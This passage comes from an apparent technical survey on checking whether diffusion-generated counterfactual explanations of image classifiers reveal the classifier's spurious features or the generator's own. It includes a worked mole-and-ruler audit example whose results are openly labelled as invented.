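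He and Gori swap the factors specific to healthy and diseased images without using a classifier. To help separate these factors from the shared ones, they train two auxiliary networks, one to predict an image's group from the shared factors alone and the other to predict the specific factors from the shared ones. Training adjusts the separation until both networks fail.

| Method | Flip rate, adding tumours | Flip rate, removing tumours |
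|---|---|---|
| He and Gori, no classifier | 95.3% | 91.4% |
| ACE | 97.7% | 89.5% |
| DiME | 94.7% | 74.1% |
| FastDiME | 90.5% | 69.6% |
| TIME | 38.9% | 34.1% |

One method that uses no classifier removed tumours more successfully than four methods that do, although its developers were promoting it and may have tuned the others less carefully. The result suggests a control that few studies include, in which an auditor compares the classifier-free edit with the explanation of the same image. If both make the same changes, the auditor could have learned everything in the explanation from the data alone.

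### Confirmation on real images

The most direct way to find out whether a feature came from the generator is to test it on real images. Augustin and colleagues took a step towards this by looking at the training photographs after DVCE produced odd edits for ImageNet classifiers. Edits towards "tench", a fish, added human hands and faces, and many tench photographs show an angler holding the fish. Edits towards "white shark" added the bars of a cage, and many shark photographs include the cage that protects the diver. Edits towards "bee" added flowers but no bee, and flowers often take up more of a bee photograph than the bee does. Edits towards "tiger cat" added a tiger's face, and that class contains actual tigers.

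This confirms that the correlations exist in the data, but not that the classifier uses them. DVCE's diffusion model also learned from ImageNet and could have picked up, even without class labels, that hands often surround this kind of fish. The training photographs therefore can't show whether the hands came from the classifier or the diffusion model.

One of their comparisons separates the classifier's contribution from the diffusion model's. Edits towards "granny smith" added text when the classifier being explained was an adversarially robust ResNet50, but not when it was a Swin transformer or a ConvNeXt. The diffusion model was the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from the classifiers. The result also slightly eases the concern about DVCE's use of a robust helper, because the same ResNet50 was the helper for the Swin transformer and the ConvNeXt, yet the edits for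 those two added no text. Augustin and colleagues suggest that these two networks rely less on text because they were first trained on a larger set of images, but say that this needs more analysis.

They also replaced the helper with two other robust networks and judged by eye that the images varied no more than they did between random seeds. This is weaker evidence that the helper does not matter, since all three networks learned from ImageNet and had the same kind of robust training.

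Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, tested suspected features on real photographs. They also found the features without a generator. For each class, they split the classifier's score into a sum of components,

$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l(x)+\text{constant},$$

where each $\alpha_l$ follows one direction in which the class's training images vary. They took ten components per class and, for each, showed a person the five training images with the highest values and a grey image that a program had altered to increase the component. In about 13 hours, this person went through all the ImageNet classes and marked 337 components as spurious. After a second person's check, 322 remained, in 233 classes.

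One of the components for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of that class's training photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues collected web photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird", including some that showed bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

The errors on these photographs come from the classifiers, which gave the label although the object was missing and no generator was involved. But the photographs do not show how often feeders have this effect. Neuhaus and colleagues used the components to find the photographs, so they probably selected feeders that raise the "hummingbird" score more than most. The test also misses features that contribute to a decision without being enough to cause it. To detect these, an auditor needs pairs of photographs that differ only in the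 feature, such as the ones Jeanneret and colleagues took of a person before and after frowning.

Some features cannot be isolated with real photographs, because nobody can photograph the same person with older skin and nothing else changed. An alternative is to intervene in the classifier. Neuhaus and colleagues remove a spurious component's positive contribution from the class score, which requires neither retraining nor edited images. If this changes the predicted label, the classifier was relying on that component, although the component may respond to more than the feature a person identified it with.

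### An audit of one suspicious feature

Suppose a classifier labels photographs of moles "benign" or "malignant", and an auditor uses a diffusion method to explain its decisions on 100 benign photographs. Every edit flips the decision and darkens the mole, and 60 also add a ruler beside it. Doctors often place a ruler next to a suspicious mole, so the classifier may have learned to associate rulers with malignancy, or the generator may have learned to draw them next to dark moles. On average, the edits raise the score for "malignant" by 3 points. The results in this example are invented.

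| Check | Result | Result that would point to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the photographs without editing them | 2 of 100 gain a ruler, and scores change by 0.1 on average | Rulers appear, or scores move much of the way to the target |
| Give the classifier random weights | 3 of 100 gain a ruler | About as many rulers as for the real classifier |
| Replace the classifier with one trained on photographs in which rulers are equally common in both classes | 45 of 100 gain a ruler | About as many rulers as for the real classifier |
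| Replace the generator | 10 of 100 gain a ruler | Far fewer rulers, although the new generator can draw them |
| Lock the ruler's area to its original pixels | Scores fall by 0.2 on average | Scores hardly fall |
| Photograph the same moles with and without a ruler | Scores are 0.2 higher with a ruler | Scores hardly differ |

Testing a classifier with random weights reveals changes that the generator makes regardless of the classifier, as in Väth and colleagues' study, but not entanglement. A random network's gradient does not consistently darken moles, so it does not lead the generator to add the ruler that goes with a dark mole. The generator also seldom draws rulers by itself, so an auditor who ran only the first two checks would probably attribute the rulers to the classifier.

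The retrained classifier does reveal it, as in the two-classifier test proposed for copyright tags. Since 45 of its 100 edits contain a ruler, most of the 60 in the original explanations would probably have appeared even if the audited classifier ignored rulers. The difference of 15 is about twice its standard error if the two sets of edits are treated as independent samples, so the audited classifier may respond slightly to rulers. The auditor should also check on real photographs that the retrained classifier ignores rulers.

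Changing the generator is informative only if the new one can generate rulers, which the auditor can test by having it reconstruct photographs that contain them. Its training data should also differ as much as possible from the first generator's. Bohacek and colleagues found that two versions of Stable Diffusion shared most of the gaps in what they could generate, and they may share correlations too. If the rulers had remained after the change, that would have been only weak evidence against the classifier, because rulers are probably correlated with suspicious moles in photographs from most clinics, and the new generator could have learned the same correlation.

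To test whether an incidental change by the generator, such as a ruler added beside a mole, affected the classifier, the auditor should restore that area's original pixels and compare scores as well as decisions. If darkening the mole moves the score far past the decision boundary, the decision will stay flipped without the ruler, even if the ruler had added a full point to the score. The auditor should restore the pixels in the finished edit rather than run a new search with the area locked, since a new search could compensate by changing something else. Restoring the pixels may leave a visible seam, so restoring an area of the same size elsewhere is a useful comparison.

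The paired photographs are the best evidence because they differ only in the ruler, and their result matches the one from the locked area. In this example, the ruler accounts for about 0.2 of the 3 points, and nearly all the rest comes from other changes, such as the darker mole. If the photographs had scored 2 points higher with a ruler, the classifier would have been relying on it heavily, even if the generator also drew rulers too often.

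All these checks start from a feature noticed in an edited picture. Every result in the table could be the same even if the classifier also used a clinic's logo that neither generator could draw. To find the logo, the auditor needs methods that work on real photographs, such as sorting them by the classifier's score, as in Sixt and colleagues' study, or inspecting the components of the score. The regions ReX finds would also help, because they can include a logo that no generator has learned to draw.
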